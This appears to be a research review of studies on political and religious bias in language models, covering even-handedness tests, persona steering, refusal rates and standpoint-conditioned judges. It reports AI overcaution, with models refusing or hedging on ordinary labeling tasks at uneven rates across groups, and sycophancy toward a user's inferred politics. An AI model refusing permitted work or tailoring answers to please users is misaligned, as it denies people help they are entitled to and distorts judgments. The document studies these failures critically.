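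The stereotype test described earlier found about equally small leans in Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, but in opposite directions. Opus 5 chose "cannot be determined" slightly more often when the right answer confirmed a stereotype, while Sonnet 5 did the reverse. In one example, a family on welfare skipped a parent-teacher conference that a well-off family attended, and Opus 5 chose "cannot be determined" when asked which family ignored its children's education. A developer who corrected a judge for one model's lean could therefore make the next model worse.

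Scores were much lower on a stricter test. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, paired subjects such as Obama and Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights, and asked models to argue for and against each. A judge compared the two replies using a list of 38 rhetorical techniques, including selective caveats, moralizing and uneven demands for proof. Grok 4.1 Fast scored highest for consistent framing among the commercial models, at 47.4 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.5 percent, GPT-5.5 38.0 percent and Grok 4.3 25.2 percent.

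These models differ from the ones Anthropic tested in 2025, but most of the drop from scores above 90 percent probably comes from the change in how even-handedness was measured. Anthropic had warned that fewer models would pass as even-handed if a test looked at more features of the replies. Neither number is the true rate of bias, but together they show that models usually give both sides a comparable amount of help and often word that help differently.

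Phan and colleagues scored helpfulness separately, because a model can frame its answers consistently by hedging all of them. A judge that scored every pair of answers 6 to 5 would likewise treat all standpoints equally but be useless for all of them. A test of softened verdicts must therefore compare the standpoints and also check that the judge separates good answers from bad ones under each.

In one of their examples, they asked GPT-5.5 to criticize Christianity, and it listed ten kinds of harm, from institutional abuse to political authoritarianism. Asked the same about Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered criticism of specific laws, movements and interpretations. Both replies included a reminder that believers are diverse, so a count of caveats would miss the difference between them. The example concerns criticism of a religion, though, and doesn't show whether a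 model that softens its criticism of Islam would apply Islamic teaching faithfully.

A Washington Post test, summarized in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, gives some indication of which standpoints models soften more. The Post asked six chatbots political questions and recorded whether each reply contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80 percent of the time and only right-leaning arguments once. Claude Opus 4.8 gave both kinds in 57 percent of replies and only left-leaning arguments in the other 43 percent, so it never made a right-leaning argument without also making a left-leaning one. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93 percent of the time.

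This looks like softening of one side. But the Post asked open questions, so it didn't test whether Claude would add left-leaning counterarguments when someone requested a conservative case. The Decoder also points out that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus, and a one-sided answer may be accurate on those issues.

### Do models resist conservative positions?

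If models lean left by default, they might also be harder to steer to the right. An early study partly supports this. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) had Llama 2, Tulu 2 and GPT-3.5 write statements in the voice of a person with a given background and opinion. GPT-4 then decided which of two opposing stances each statement supported.

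Among the Llama-based models, those trained with human feedback expressed the assigned stance 90.3 percent of the time, compared with 81.1 percent for those trained only on example answers. Feedback training made models easier to steer toward conservative stances, but the gain was larger for stances associated with liberals and with women. The models also differed in their training data, so feedback training may not fully explain these differences.

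Liu and colleagues gave each model the original survey questions to see which side it took by default, then checked whether it was easier to steer toward that side. It was in 51.5 percent of cases, barely above chance. A model's left-leaning survey answers are therefore a poor guide to how well it can express a conservative view on request.

More recent work seems at first to reverse the claim. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. Some prompts began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", and others said "progressive Democrat" instead. The conservative version moved the answers about 8 times as far as the progressive one.

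The starting point can produce such a ratio without any difference in willingness. Imagine a scale from 0, the typical progressive answer, to 100, the typical conservative one, with a model that starts at s. If it covers the same fraction f of the distance to whichever end the prompt calls for, it moves f × s points to the left or f × (100 − s) points to the right. The fraction cancels out:

rightward shift ÷ leftward shift = (100 − s) ÷ s

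A model that starts at about 11 moves eight times as far to the right as to the left, even though it follows both cues equally well. The two distances would be equal if it started at 50.

The data fit this explanation fairly well. With no stated identity, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers on 70 to 77 percent of the questions, so there was much more room to move right than left. The progressive cue raised that share to between 85 and 93 percent, and the conservative cue cut it to between 14 and 43 percent. At the midpoints of these ranges, the conservative shift is about three times the progressive one, close to the ratio of the room to move right to the room to move left.

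The 8.0 figure comes from a finer measure, the distance between a model's answer and the spread of answers among Democrats or Republicans. A model that already gives the typical Democratic answer can't get much closer on that measure, which probably makes the ratio larger.

Törnberg and Schimmel also found that models with a stronger left lean moved further right, with a correlation of 0.80. They take this as evidence against the idea that models resist conservative cues. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because they tested only six models and used each model's starting position to calculate both its lean and its shift.

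When asked which answer the user wanted to hear, the models named the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time if the user stated no identity, compared with 87 percent for a progressive user and 19 percent for a conservative one. Verdicts from a judge with no assigned standpoint therefore shouldn't be treated as a neutral midpoint.

A sentence about the user is not an instruction to adopt a view, however, and some of the shift may be ordinary sycophancy. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, came closer to a judge's situation. They put descriptions of a persona's beliefs in the system prompt, in the form "You believe...", and had seven models respond to 70 political statements on a five-point scale. They measured how far each model moved from its default and how far it remained from the target. The averages for the most extreme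 personas, in points on scales from 0 to 100, were:

| Persona | Distance moved | Distance left to target |
|---|---|---|
| Economic left | 37.8 | 7.9 |
| Economic right | 52.0 | 11.5 |
| Social libertarian | 25.5 | 27.3 |
| Social authoritarian | 49.3 | 17.1 |

The models shifted more for the economic right than for the economic left but ended slightly further from the target position. They also shifted more for the authoritarian persona, but in that case they ended closer to the target. Bućan and colleagues attribute the larger rightward shifts to the models' starting positions, since none began on the traditional side of the social scale.

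Their results on a separate scale, from authority at 0 to liberty at 100, suggest that this is only part of the explanation. The models started at about 56 on average. With the authoritarian persona they fell to about 6, which is 89 percent of the available distance, and with the libertarian persona they rose by 29 points, or 67 percent. Even allowing for the starting point, then, the models moved further toward authority, which is the opposite of what resistance would produce.

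Middle answers also almost disappeared. The models chose "neutral" 38 percent of the time without a persona, 2 percent under the most extreme economic-left persona, and less than 1 percent under the authoritarian and libertarian ones. This is some evidence against softening, but the personas were long and emphatic, and the models had to return a single label with no space for a disclaimer. A one-line instruction to apply Catholic moral teaching might well leave more verdicts in the middle.

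### Unusual combinations of views

A study of smaller open-weight models does find a weaker response to one right-wing persona. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire, in 14 languages and with many variations in wording. They counted how often an answer pointed in the direction of the assigned persona, where guessing would give 50 percent. The largest model in each family did as follows:

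| Persona | Gemma 3 27B, economic | Gemma 3 27B, social | Qwen 3 32B, economic | Qwen 3 32B, social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian left | 84% | 94% | 79% | 89% |
| Libertarian right | 85% | 70% | 76% | 68% |
| Authoritarian left | 89% | 53% | 83% | 46% |
| Authoritarian right | 77% | 81% | 67% | 75% |

Both models followed the authoritarian right less fully than the libertarian left. A different starting point can't explain the gap, because the table shows the models' final answers rather than how far they moved. The gap may not be softening, though, since a convincing authoritarian conservative wouldn't necessarily take the authoritarian side of every statement, and one statement in the test is about racial superiority. Calling 81 percent too low would require evidence of how such a person answers.

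The largest failure was on the authoritarian left. The models gave left-wing answers on economics but did little better or worse than chance on social questions. A search found refusal phrases in only 0.04 percent of the written explanations on social questions, so refusals don't explain the failure. In one case, Gemma rejected "an eye for an eye" in favor of rehabilitation and attention to the social causes of crime. Its answer was fluent and sounded left-wing but didn't reflect the authoritarian half of the persona, which would look like leakage if the model were acting as a judge.

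Two other studies found similar trouble with mixed views. In Liu and colleagues' study, models expressed the assigned political stance 92.5 percent of the time when it was typical of the persona's political group, and 75.9 percent when it was not, as with a liberal who supports more military spending. Sometimes they reverted to the group's stereotypical stance. Bućan and colleagues asked seven models for economic and social positions together, and all seven came closer to the familiar pairings of left with progressive and right with traditional than to the opposite ones. The questionnaire might cause some of this difference if its economic and social items overlap.

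The Catholic Church opposes both abortion and the death penalty, an unusual combination by American standards. A judge that treated "Catholic" as roughly "conservative" might do well on questions about cohabitation but badly on capital punishment. A test limited to left and right would miss this error, but a developer could include questions on which Church teaching departs from the usual conservative position.

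### Answers that leave religion out

Models can also leave religious views out of an answer altogether. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, asked 27 models 150 everyday questions on subjects such as grief, honesty and marriage. None of the questions mentioned religion. A Gemini model checked each answer for any reference to a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader. On average, 8.4 percent of answers contained one.

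The researchers compared this with the views of 1,125 Americans, who rated how much they would expect a religious reference if the question came up between two ordinary people. The average response was around "maybe". But the researchers started with 343 questions and kept the 150 where people's expectations and the models' answers differed most, so the benchmark exaggerates the gap, and 8.4 percent is not an estimate for everyday questions.

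The scoring has weaknesses too. In one published example, GPT-5.4 suggests that someone who regrets past mistakes talk to a "therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor". The answer received a zero, although a spiritual advisor could reasonably count as a religious leader. The paper also contradicts itself about grief, listing it among the topics with the most religious references in one passage and among those with the fewest in another.

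A model that never mentions prayer to a grieving user has omitted religion, which is different from hedging. It would be hedging if it gave requested Catholic advice and added that not everyone finds prayer helpful. The same kind of sentence can also count in opposite ways. "Some people find comfort in prayer" would earn a secular answer full marks on this benchmark, while "some couples prefer to live together first" would be a hedge in a Catholic answer. A low score on this benchmark is no evidence that a model would soften a religious standpoint when told to use it.

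Omission could still limit a value-conditioned judge, because the judge can only choose between the answers it receives. If each answer had an independent 8.4 percent chance of mentioning religion, neither answer would mention it in 84 percent of pairs. That share would be higher if the mentions were concentrated on a few questions. A Catholic judge could still prefer the answer whose advice was closer to Church teaching, but it could rarely reward an answer for giving the religious reasons.

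## What happens when a model must rate text from an assigned standpoint?

Recent models seldom refuse to label text from an assigned standpoint, at least when the prompt asks only for a label. Some older models refused often, and more for some groups than for others. But when researchers compared models' labels with ratings by real people, naming a group in the prompt sometimes made the labels less like that group's ratings.

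These experiments come closer to a value-conditioned judge than the survey questions and essays discussed so far, because the standpoint is part of the task instead of the user's own, and the model has to rate someone else's text. However, most of them assign an identity such as "a Muslim person" rather than a body of teaching, and none takes place inside a training run.

### Labeling text for fifteen personas

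Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, asked 16 open-weight models how a certain kind of person would label a text. A prompt might ask whether a Muslim person would classify a comment as offensive. The 15 personas varied by gender, race, religion or disability. Two of the three tasks involved sensitive content: rating comments for offensiveness and rating emails for politeness. The third was logical inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each model received about 127,000 prompts.

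Refusals averaged 14.68 percent for offensiveness, 5.64 percent for politeness and 1.37 percent for logical inference. The averages conceal very large differences between models, some of which appear here:

| Model | Offensiveness | Politeness | Logical inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 87.36% | 35.69% | 12.56% |
| Llama 2 7B | 76.54% | 30.08% | 8.87% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.45% | 1.59% | 0.06% |
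| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.10% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 17.27% | 11.86% | 0.15% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.19% | 0.03% | 0.08% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 13.18% | 7.71% | 0.05% |

The two Llama 2 models account for about 70 percent of the average refusal rate on the offensiveness task. Without them the average would be 5 percent, and the median model refused about 2 percent of the time. Newer Llama and Qwen models hardly refused at all, while the second generation of Gemma refused more than the first. In a statistical comparison of four factors, the choice of model mattered most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording of the prompt. All 16 models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a current judge would refuse.

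Averaged across models and tasks, refusal rates were highest for the Black persona, at 14.67 percent, followed by the White persona, at 12.34 percent. The rates were 8.33 percent for the Muslim persona, 5.62 percent for the Christian one and 4.49 percent for the atheist one. With model, task and wording held constant, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues estimated that, compared with an atheist persona, the odds of a refusal were about 3.7 times as high for a Muslim persona, 2.9 times as high for a Jewish one and 1.6 times as high for a Christian one.

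Assigning a religious identity raised refusals in this study, but much less for Christians than for Muslims. The high refusal figure for White personas is hard to reconcile with the idea that models refuse only to protect vulnerable groups. The personas included no political outlooks, so the results can't show whether models would refuse more often when asked to judge as a conservative than as a progressive.

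### When "No" is an answer

A more basic problem is that the refusal counts may include actual verdicts. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it began with one of a list of phrases, such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot", or "No" followed by a comma or a period. Several of the prompts were worded as yes-or-no questions, so a model could reasonably reply, "No, a Muslim person would not classify this as offensive," and the software would have counted that verdict as a refusal.

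Nobody checked the replies by hand, so the size of the error is unknown, but one comparison suggests it may be large. Three of the nine prompt wordings let the model answer freely. Two asked "would a Muslim person classify...", which is a yes-or-no question. The other began "A Muslim person would label this text as...", which invites a label more than a yes or no. The odds of a counted refusal were about a fifth as high with that wording as with the first of the two questions. Verdicts miscounted as refusals would produce this pattern, but the wording could also have changed how often models truly refused.

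The same error could affect several of the study's other results. Qwen 1.5 32B and Gemma 2 9B almost never refused to rate offensiveness without a persona, but refused 17 and 13 percent of the time with one. This difference may not show that an assigned identity triggers refusals, because the prompts without a persona appear to have been plain instructions to classify the text, and "No" would be a strange reply to those.

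Differences in refusal rates between personas could partly reflect "No" answers counted as refusals. If a model predicted that one group would find fewer comments offensive, it would answer "No" more often for that group and seem to refuse more. This can't explain every refusal, because Llama 2 13B also refused an eighth of the logical inference prompts, where a bare "No" makes little sense. The explanation is most plausible for the models with moderate refusal rates.

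Phrase lists can also miss refusals. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) describes simulations of classic psychology experiments with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The model wrote its refusals with curly apostrophes, but the list contained straight ones, so the software at first filed the refusals as unreadable answers. A developer who audits a judge should read a sample of replies from every category, including those the software failed to parse.

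### Forced and unforced wording

Most prompts for judges ask for a letter or a score, which leaves the model less room to decline than a conversation does. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues varied that room with three kinds of prompt. Unforced prompts left the form of the reply open. Semi-forced prompts added "Only answer with the label", and forced prompts also required the model to pick one of the options.

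They report that models tended to refuse more when the wording was unforced. This was true of three of the five models whose offensiveness rates they highlight, but not of the two that refused most. The right-hand column below is calculated from each model's unforced and overall rates.

| Model | Unforced | Semi-forced and forced combined |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 55% | about 8% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 52% | below 1% |
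| Gemma 2 9B | 40% | below 1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 74% | about 94% |
| Llama 2 7B | 61% | about 84% |

In Qwen 1.5 32B and Gemma 2 9B, stricter wording removed almost every counted refusal. Nearly all of this effect seems to come from the request to answer only with the label, since the further instruction to pick an option made little difference across the whole study. Some of the drop may again come from how refusals were counted. A model that has to reply with a label will write "not offensive" where it might otherwise have written "No", and only "No" would count as a refusal. Llama 2 refused even more often under the stricter wording.

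Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *'A Woman is More Culturally Knowledgeable than A Man?'*, also used strict wording and found very few refusals. They gave four models 36 personas and asked whether various behaviors were socially acceptable in a given country or region. They told the models to answer "yes" or "no" (or "neutral" for one data set) without explanation. The highest count was 53 refusals, from Gemma 2 27B as a transgender man, on a data set of about 36,000 norms. The same model refused 42 times as a Black person and 24 times as a White person, while GPT-4o-mini never refused.

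Requiring a model to choose an answer can hide its reluctance without removing it. Suppose a model judging from a Catholic standpoint refuses a fifth of comparisons when it can answer freely and none when it must choose a letter. On the comparisons it used to refuse, it might now give the Catholic verdict, fall back on its default values or choose almost at random. A developer can check by running the same pairs with both prompts. The stricter prompt has solved the problem if the forced verdicts are as accurate on the pairs that drew refusals as on the rest, but has only hidden the refusals if their accuracy on those pairs is close to chance.

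### Political labels and small changes of wording

In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) gave seven models 162 personas, including people with conservative, liberal, nationalist and fascist ideologies. The tasks ranged from answering questions about mathematics and history to rating 626 tweets for racism and offensiveness.

Models assigned the fascist persona refused 10.53 percent of the time, averaged over models and tasks. The nationalist persona had the second-highest refusal rate among the ideologies, 3.85 percent, so the conservative and liberal personas averaged no more than that. Mainstream political labels apparently caused few refusals even in 2024. However, the averages include many factual questions, so the refusal rate on the tweets could be higher, and the rates for conservatives and liberals could differ.

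Luz de Araujo and Roth also measured how much refusal rates vary when only the wording of a persona changes. They ran thirty paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" and compared the spread in refusal rates with the spread among real personas. In all seven models, rates varied more between ideologies than between these paraphrases. For several other kinds of persona, some models showed no such difference.

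The word used for a group could greatly affect how often a model refuses. Gemma 7B refused 28.73 percent of prompts for a "black person" and 3.00 percent for an "african-american person". On questions about social attitudes, GPT-4 was three times as likely to refuse as a "homosexual person" than as a "gay person". A judge might also respond differently to "traditional Catholic moral teaching", "the Catechism" and "a devout Catholic". A developer should conclude that a judge refuses more as a Catholic than as a secular progressive only if the difference in refusal rates is larger than the differences between paraphrases of each standpoint.

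Adding a persona can reduce refusals. One experiment in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* tests favoritism between arbitrary groups, such as people sorted by whether they prefer the paintings of Klee or Kandinsky. In one version, gpt-oss-120B refused 23.8 percent of the time with no persona, but only 2.5 percent with an agreeable persona and 1.9 percent with a disagreeable one. Perhaps the persona made the task look more like fiction.

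### Judges that cannot refuse

A judge that always returns a label may still not return the one the group would give. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this with 23 open-weight models and ratings from about 970 people of known gender, age, race and education. The models rated Reddit comments for offensiveness, emails for politeness and tweets for intimacy on a five-point scale. Some prompts included a profile, such as that of a White person aged 35 to 39.

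Every prompt ended partway through the model's own answer, just after an opening bracket, so a letter from A to E had to come next. The researchers read the probabilities the model assigned to the five letters and scaled them to sum to one, much as Bai and colleagues did when they turned a judge's probabilities into training labels. This method cannot record refusals, because it produces a complete set of ratings even for a model that would otherwise refuse.

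Occhipinti and colleagues report that the five letters received at least 99.7 percent of the probability in every instruction-tuned model (one trained further to follow requests), and that adding a profile barely changed this. They infer that the profiles affected how the models judged but not whether they answered. This inference is weaker than it seems, because a model whose answer already starts with a bracket has little to write except one of the letters. Occhipinti and colleagues also did not compare the probabilities with the models' freely written answers, and earlier research has found that the two can disagree.

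The researchers compared a model with a group using the whole spread of ratings instead of the average. For example, four men and four women rated a Reddit comment that attacked religious politicians over laws about women's bodies. The table shows their ratings beside those of Llama 3.1 70B.

| | A: not offensive at all | B | C | D | E: very offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
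| Llama as a man | 12% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 1% |
| Four women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Llama as a woman | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama with no profile | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% |

The men and the women have the same average rating, but the men agree on a mild view while the women are split. The earth mover's distance captures this difference. It treats each spread as a pile of earth and measures how much would have to move, and how many steps, to turn one pile into the other. The calculation uses running totals, meaning the share of ratings at A, at A or B, and so on up to D:

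distance = |F(A) − G(A)| + |F(B) − G(B)| + |F(C) − G(C)| + |F(D) − G(D)|

score = 1 − distance ÷ 4

Here F is the model's running total and G is the group's. The totals are 0, 50, 100 and 100 percent for the men, and 12, 58, 86 and 99 percent for Llama as a man. The gaps of 12, 8, 14 and 1 points add up to 35 points, or 0.35 steps. The largest possible distance is 4 steps, which occurs when one side puts everything on A and the other puts everything on E, so the score is 1 − 0.35 ÷ 4, or 0.91.

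Without a profile, Llama scored 0.76 against the same men, so the profile helped considerably. For the women, the profile raised the score only from 0.64 to 0.67. Llama rated the comment fairly offensive without a profile, but with one it predicted with near certainty that a woman would not mind the comment. It did not predict the response of the woman who found it very offensive.

Across all texts, profiles improved the match with every group in base models, which have had no instruction tuning. In instruction-tuned models, the average effect was close to zero because gains for some groups canceled losses for others. The match improved for White people and men, and got worse for women and for Asian and Black people. The largest losses were on offensiveness, where the score fell by 0.074 for Black people and 0.087 for Black women. A fall of 0.074 equals moving about 30 percent of the judge's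 probability one step further from the group's real ratings. Larger models did no better at using a profile.

Education was an exception to the split between advantaged and disadvantaged groups. The match got worse for people with graduate degrees and better for people who had only finished high school. The gains for majority groups also depended on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers reworded it as an interview in which the model introduced itself, profiles made the match worse for all sixteen groups, including White people and men. The losses for minority groups are therefore the more reliable part of the finding.

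The profiles seem to have led the models to apply an expectation about the group, which could exaggerate a real difference, invent one or reverse it. Softening doesn't explain these errors. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters found the comments 0.052 more offensive than the average rater did, but a Black profile raised the ratings of tuned models by 0.080. Women rated offensiveness almost the same as everyone else, but a female profile raised the ratings by 0.039. Asian raters found emails slightly less polite than average, while an Asian profile made the models rate them as more polite.

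A value-conditioned judge could fail in the same way. If told to apply Catholic teaching, it might mark down any answer that mentions contraception, even one that explains the Church's position correctly. The comparison is not exact. The study included no religious or political groups, and a model judging as a Catholic can rely on written doctrine, while a model rating a Reddit comment as a Black woman has no equivalent text.

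### Judges in the role of Christian experts

In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) had language models judge answers from a Christian standpoint. Their benchmark used 20 models' answers to 807 questions about seven areas of life. For each area, a language model took the role of a Christian expert and scored the answers against a rubric based on beliefs that the major Christian traditions share. They compared the results with scores from an earlier version of the benchmark, whose judges applied a broad, pluralistic idea of a good life.

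All four authors work at Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and other Christian organizations, so the company could benefit from a finding that general-purpose models fall short of Christian standards. That is a reason to look closely at how they checked their judges, but it is not evidence that the scores are wrong.

| Area | Change | Pluralistic judges | Christian judges |
|---|---|---|---|
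| Overall | −17 | 78 | 61 |
| Faith | −31 | 79 | 48 |
| Happiness | −21 | 82 | 61 |
| Meaning | −19 | 74 | 55 |
| Finances | −16 | 83 | 67 |
| Relationships | −11 | 84 | 73 |
| Character | −10 | 66 | 56 |
| Health | −5 | 80 | 75 |

Every model scored 10 to 22 points lower with the Christian judges. Skytland and colleagues conclude that the models default to a "Procedural Secularism", which favors personal autonomy and therapeutic language over religious commitments. The scores are also evidence about the judges, which is more relevant here.

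The results are reasonable evidence that language models will apply a Christian standard when a developer asks for one. The judges gave lower scores under the Christian standard than under the pluralistic one, whereas judges unwilling to apply it would presumably have scored the answers much as before. Scores fell most on faith and least on health, where Christian and secular advice largely agree. Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 dropped from a tie for first to a tie for eighth, while a Qwen 3 model rose from a tie for sixth to first. Such a change in ranking would have been less likely if the judges had merely become stricter.

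The evidence is incomplete even on whether models are willing to judge from an assigned standpoint. The rubric changed along with the judge's role, so the drop could have come from a judge following the new criteria and ignoring the role. Skytland and colleagues do not report how often judges refused, and they deliberately left out partisan and highly polarizing subjects. Their judges scored advice on forgiveness, money and purpose, and rarely if ever had to apply Christian teaching to a question like abortion, which drew many refusals from Claude Haiku.

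The judge's accuracy is largely untested. A judge would also have produced a large drop if it demanded a Bible verse in every answer about household budgets or had a crude idea of what Christians believe. In a check described in an appendix, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini judged a subset of the questions and ranked the models consistently. The appendix reports high correlations but gives no figures. Both judges come from the same company and generation, so they could easily share mistakes. By contrast, Kadous and colleagues published how closely the two judges in FaithfulBench agreed.

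Human experts reviewed the questions but not the judges' scores. The paper lists validation by theologians, pastors and ordinary believers as future work. Anyone else would find this validation hard to do, because neither the full set of questions nor the models' answers have been released.

One of the published examples shows why such a check would be useful. A user asks how to forgive a friend, and the lower-scoring answer recommends journaling, therapy and time. It adds that forgiving someone does not mean reconciling with them if that isn't safe. The evaluation criticizes this answer for not mentioning Scripture or reconciliation, but the answer does mention reconciliation, and under the benchmark's rules an answer can score highly without citing the Bible. A pastor might still prefer the other answer, which quotes Ephesians and suggests prayer, but would probably give better reasons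 than the evaluation did.

### Opposed standpoints on the same text

None of the experiments so far compares a conservative judge with a progressive one on the same material. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, come closest. They gave six models some 200,000 short descriptions of invented people and had the models take the Political Compass Test as each of them. For every model they then picked the personas with the most extreme results, including 100 from each corner of the compass, and had the model label posts as hateful or not. The three text models flagged these shares of 10,000 posts:

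| Model | Authoritarian right | Libertarian left |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.9% | 31.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.5% | 36.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 29.1% | 32.5% |

The differences between personas were small but ran in the same direction in all three models. Overall accuracy barely changed, which makes the effect easy to miss. Llama 3.1 70B was right about 79 percent of the time as the authoritarian right and 78 percent as the libertarian left. But it caught 84 percent of the hateful posts as the libertarian left, compared with 74 percent as the authoritarian right, and it also raised more false alarms. Civelli and colleagues also found that when posts attacked political groups, the models tended to defend their assigned persona's side and play down hostility toward the other side.

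These judges clearly did not return the same verdicts under every persona. It is less clear whether they represented the standpoints well, because the correct answers came from the data set and not from people who hold those views. The personas also described individuals, and were chosen by how the model answered a questionnaire when playing them. Telling a judge to apply conservative Christian ethics is a more direct instruction, and could produce either more refusals or more faithful verdicts.

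Searches of recent preprints found no study that compares how often models refuse when assigned to judge from opposed value systems, although one may well exist. The claim that they refuse more often for disfavored standpoints therefore rests on analogy with findings about users' politics, demographic personas and essay requests. The actual difference could be larger or smaller than the analogy suggests, because ranking answers by an assigned standard differs from both conversation and labeling.

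It would not be difficult to test this directly by giving one judge the same pairs of answers under a Catholic instruction, a secular progressive instruction and no assigned standpoint, with several paraphrases of each and both free and forced wording. Researchers would need to save the first reply to every prompt, as Macmillan-Scott and colleagues did for their survey questions, because automatic retries erase refusals from the final data. They would also need Catholics and secular progressives to judge a sample of the pairs, to help them tell a faithful verdict from a default or a caricature.

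The test would have to be fairly large if refusals are as rare as they seem to be in recent models. If a judge refused 2 percent of the time under one standpoint and 4 percent under the other, researchers using a separate set of pairs for each standpoint would need about 1,100 pairs per set to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Existing projects are much larger. *PERSONA* (2024) describes a data set of 317,200 pairs of feedback from models playing 1,586 invented people. A developer who already runs role-played judges on that scale could probably get a first estimate from its own logs, provided that it kept the replies without a verdict.

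## Why would a model treat standpoints differently?

At least five things could make a model refuse or hedge more when judging from some standpoints than from others. Safety training may have led it to associate certain groups with harm, or rules against taking sides may have led it to avoid seeming to endorse a view. It may adjust its answers to the user's apparent identity, it may lack information about the standpoint, or separate software may block the request. The first two explanations have the most evidence, but experiments so far don't separate them well.

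### A learned link between groups and harm

Many of the requests that safety training teaches a model to refuse are attacks on a race, religion or other group. The model may learn to react to the groups' names as well as to the abuse. If so, a model asked to judge as a Catholic would refuse mostly where Church teaching disapproves of something associated with a protected group, such as same-sex marriage, and seldom on questions about cohabitation or honesty.

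The most detailed evidence comes from a study of joke requests. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) wrote 80 requests for jokes, half lighthearted and half openly hostile. They filled in 33 identities as the person telling the joke or the person it was about, and sent the requests to five models from 2024 and 2025. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model refused the pairing on the left than the same pairing with the two roles swapped. The pairs shown had the widest gaps in their categories.

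| Joke | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy person about a poor one | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| Able-bodied person about a disabled one | 50.0 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
| Straight person about a gay one | 45.0 | 37.5 | 41.3 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| White person about a Black one | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
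| Atheist about a Jewish person | 31.3 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 8.8 | 3.8 |

GPT-4o decided which replies were refusals. When Llama 3 70B classified the same replies, the gap in refusals kept the same direction for 42 of the 44 pairs of identities, including all 18 with a gap above 20 points. The two exceptions, blind and deaf people and bisexual and gay people, had gaps below 5 points to begin with. A human annotator agreed with GPT-4o on 97 percent of a sample of 1,540 replies. The pattern is therefore not an artifact of using GPT-4o as the judge, though these checks don't show what causes it.

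Kim and colleagues emphasize that models penalize privileged speakers, but their own figures suggest that the target of the joke usually matters more. They also ran every request without naming a speaker, which allows a rough separation of the two effects. Write R(A→B) for the refusal rate when A jokes about B, and R(B) for the rate when the request names only the target. The speaker effect is then S(A→B) = R(A→B) − R(B), and the gap between the two directions splits into two parts:

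R(A→B) − R(B→A) = [R(B) − R(A)] + [S(A→B) − S(B→A)]

The first bracket depends only on the targets and the second on the speakers. For rich and poor people, naming the speaker made no significant difference in any model. With 80 requests in each direction, the test could miss effects of up to about 15 points. Speakers might therefore account for some of Claude's 67.5-point gap, but most of it must come from greater caution about jokes targeting the poor.

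The results for religion are mixed. On average, the four models other than Grok refused 73 percent of requests for a Christian's joke about a Muslim and 60 percent for the reverse. Between Christians and atheists, the pair closest to a Catholic and a secular judge, the gap was only 3.5 points across all five models. When asked for jokes about Christians, Claude refused 15 points more often for a Muslim or Hindu speaker than for an unnamed one, which a simple ranking of groups by privilege would not predict.

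Grok's small gaps suggest that a developer's training choices matter, since the other four models presumably learned from similar internet text. But Grok's verdicts were uneven in another experiment, in which Kim and colleagues gave the models existing jokes, named a speaker and a listener, and asked whether the speaker meant well. Across the five models, the verdict on a joke about Chinese people was "malicious" 73 percent of the time when a White person told it to a Black person, and 44 percent when the roles were reversed. A faster version of Grok 4 was about as uneven on such jokes as Claude and GPT-4o. The models could have answered "uncertain" but rarely did. A speaker's identity can be fair evidence of intent, so some unevenness may be reasonable, but a developer shouldn't assume that a model that rarely refuses will judge consistently.

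Harmful material can also make a judge refuse a purely descriptive task. In Li and colleagues' study of 200 harmful requests, GPT-5.5 had to classify other models' replies and declined to do so for about 0.5 percent of them.

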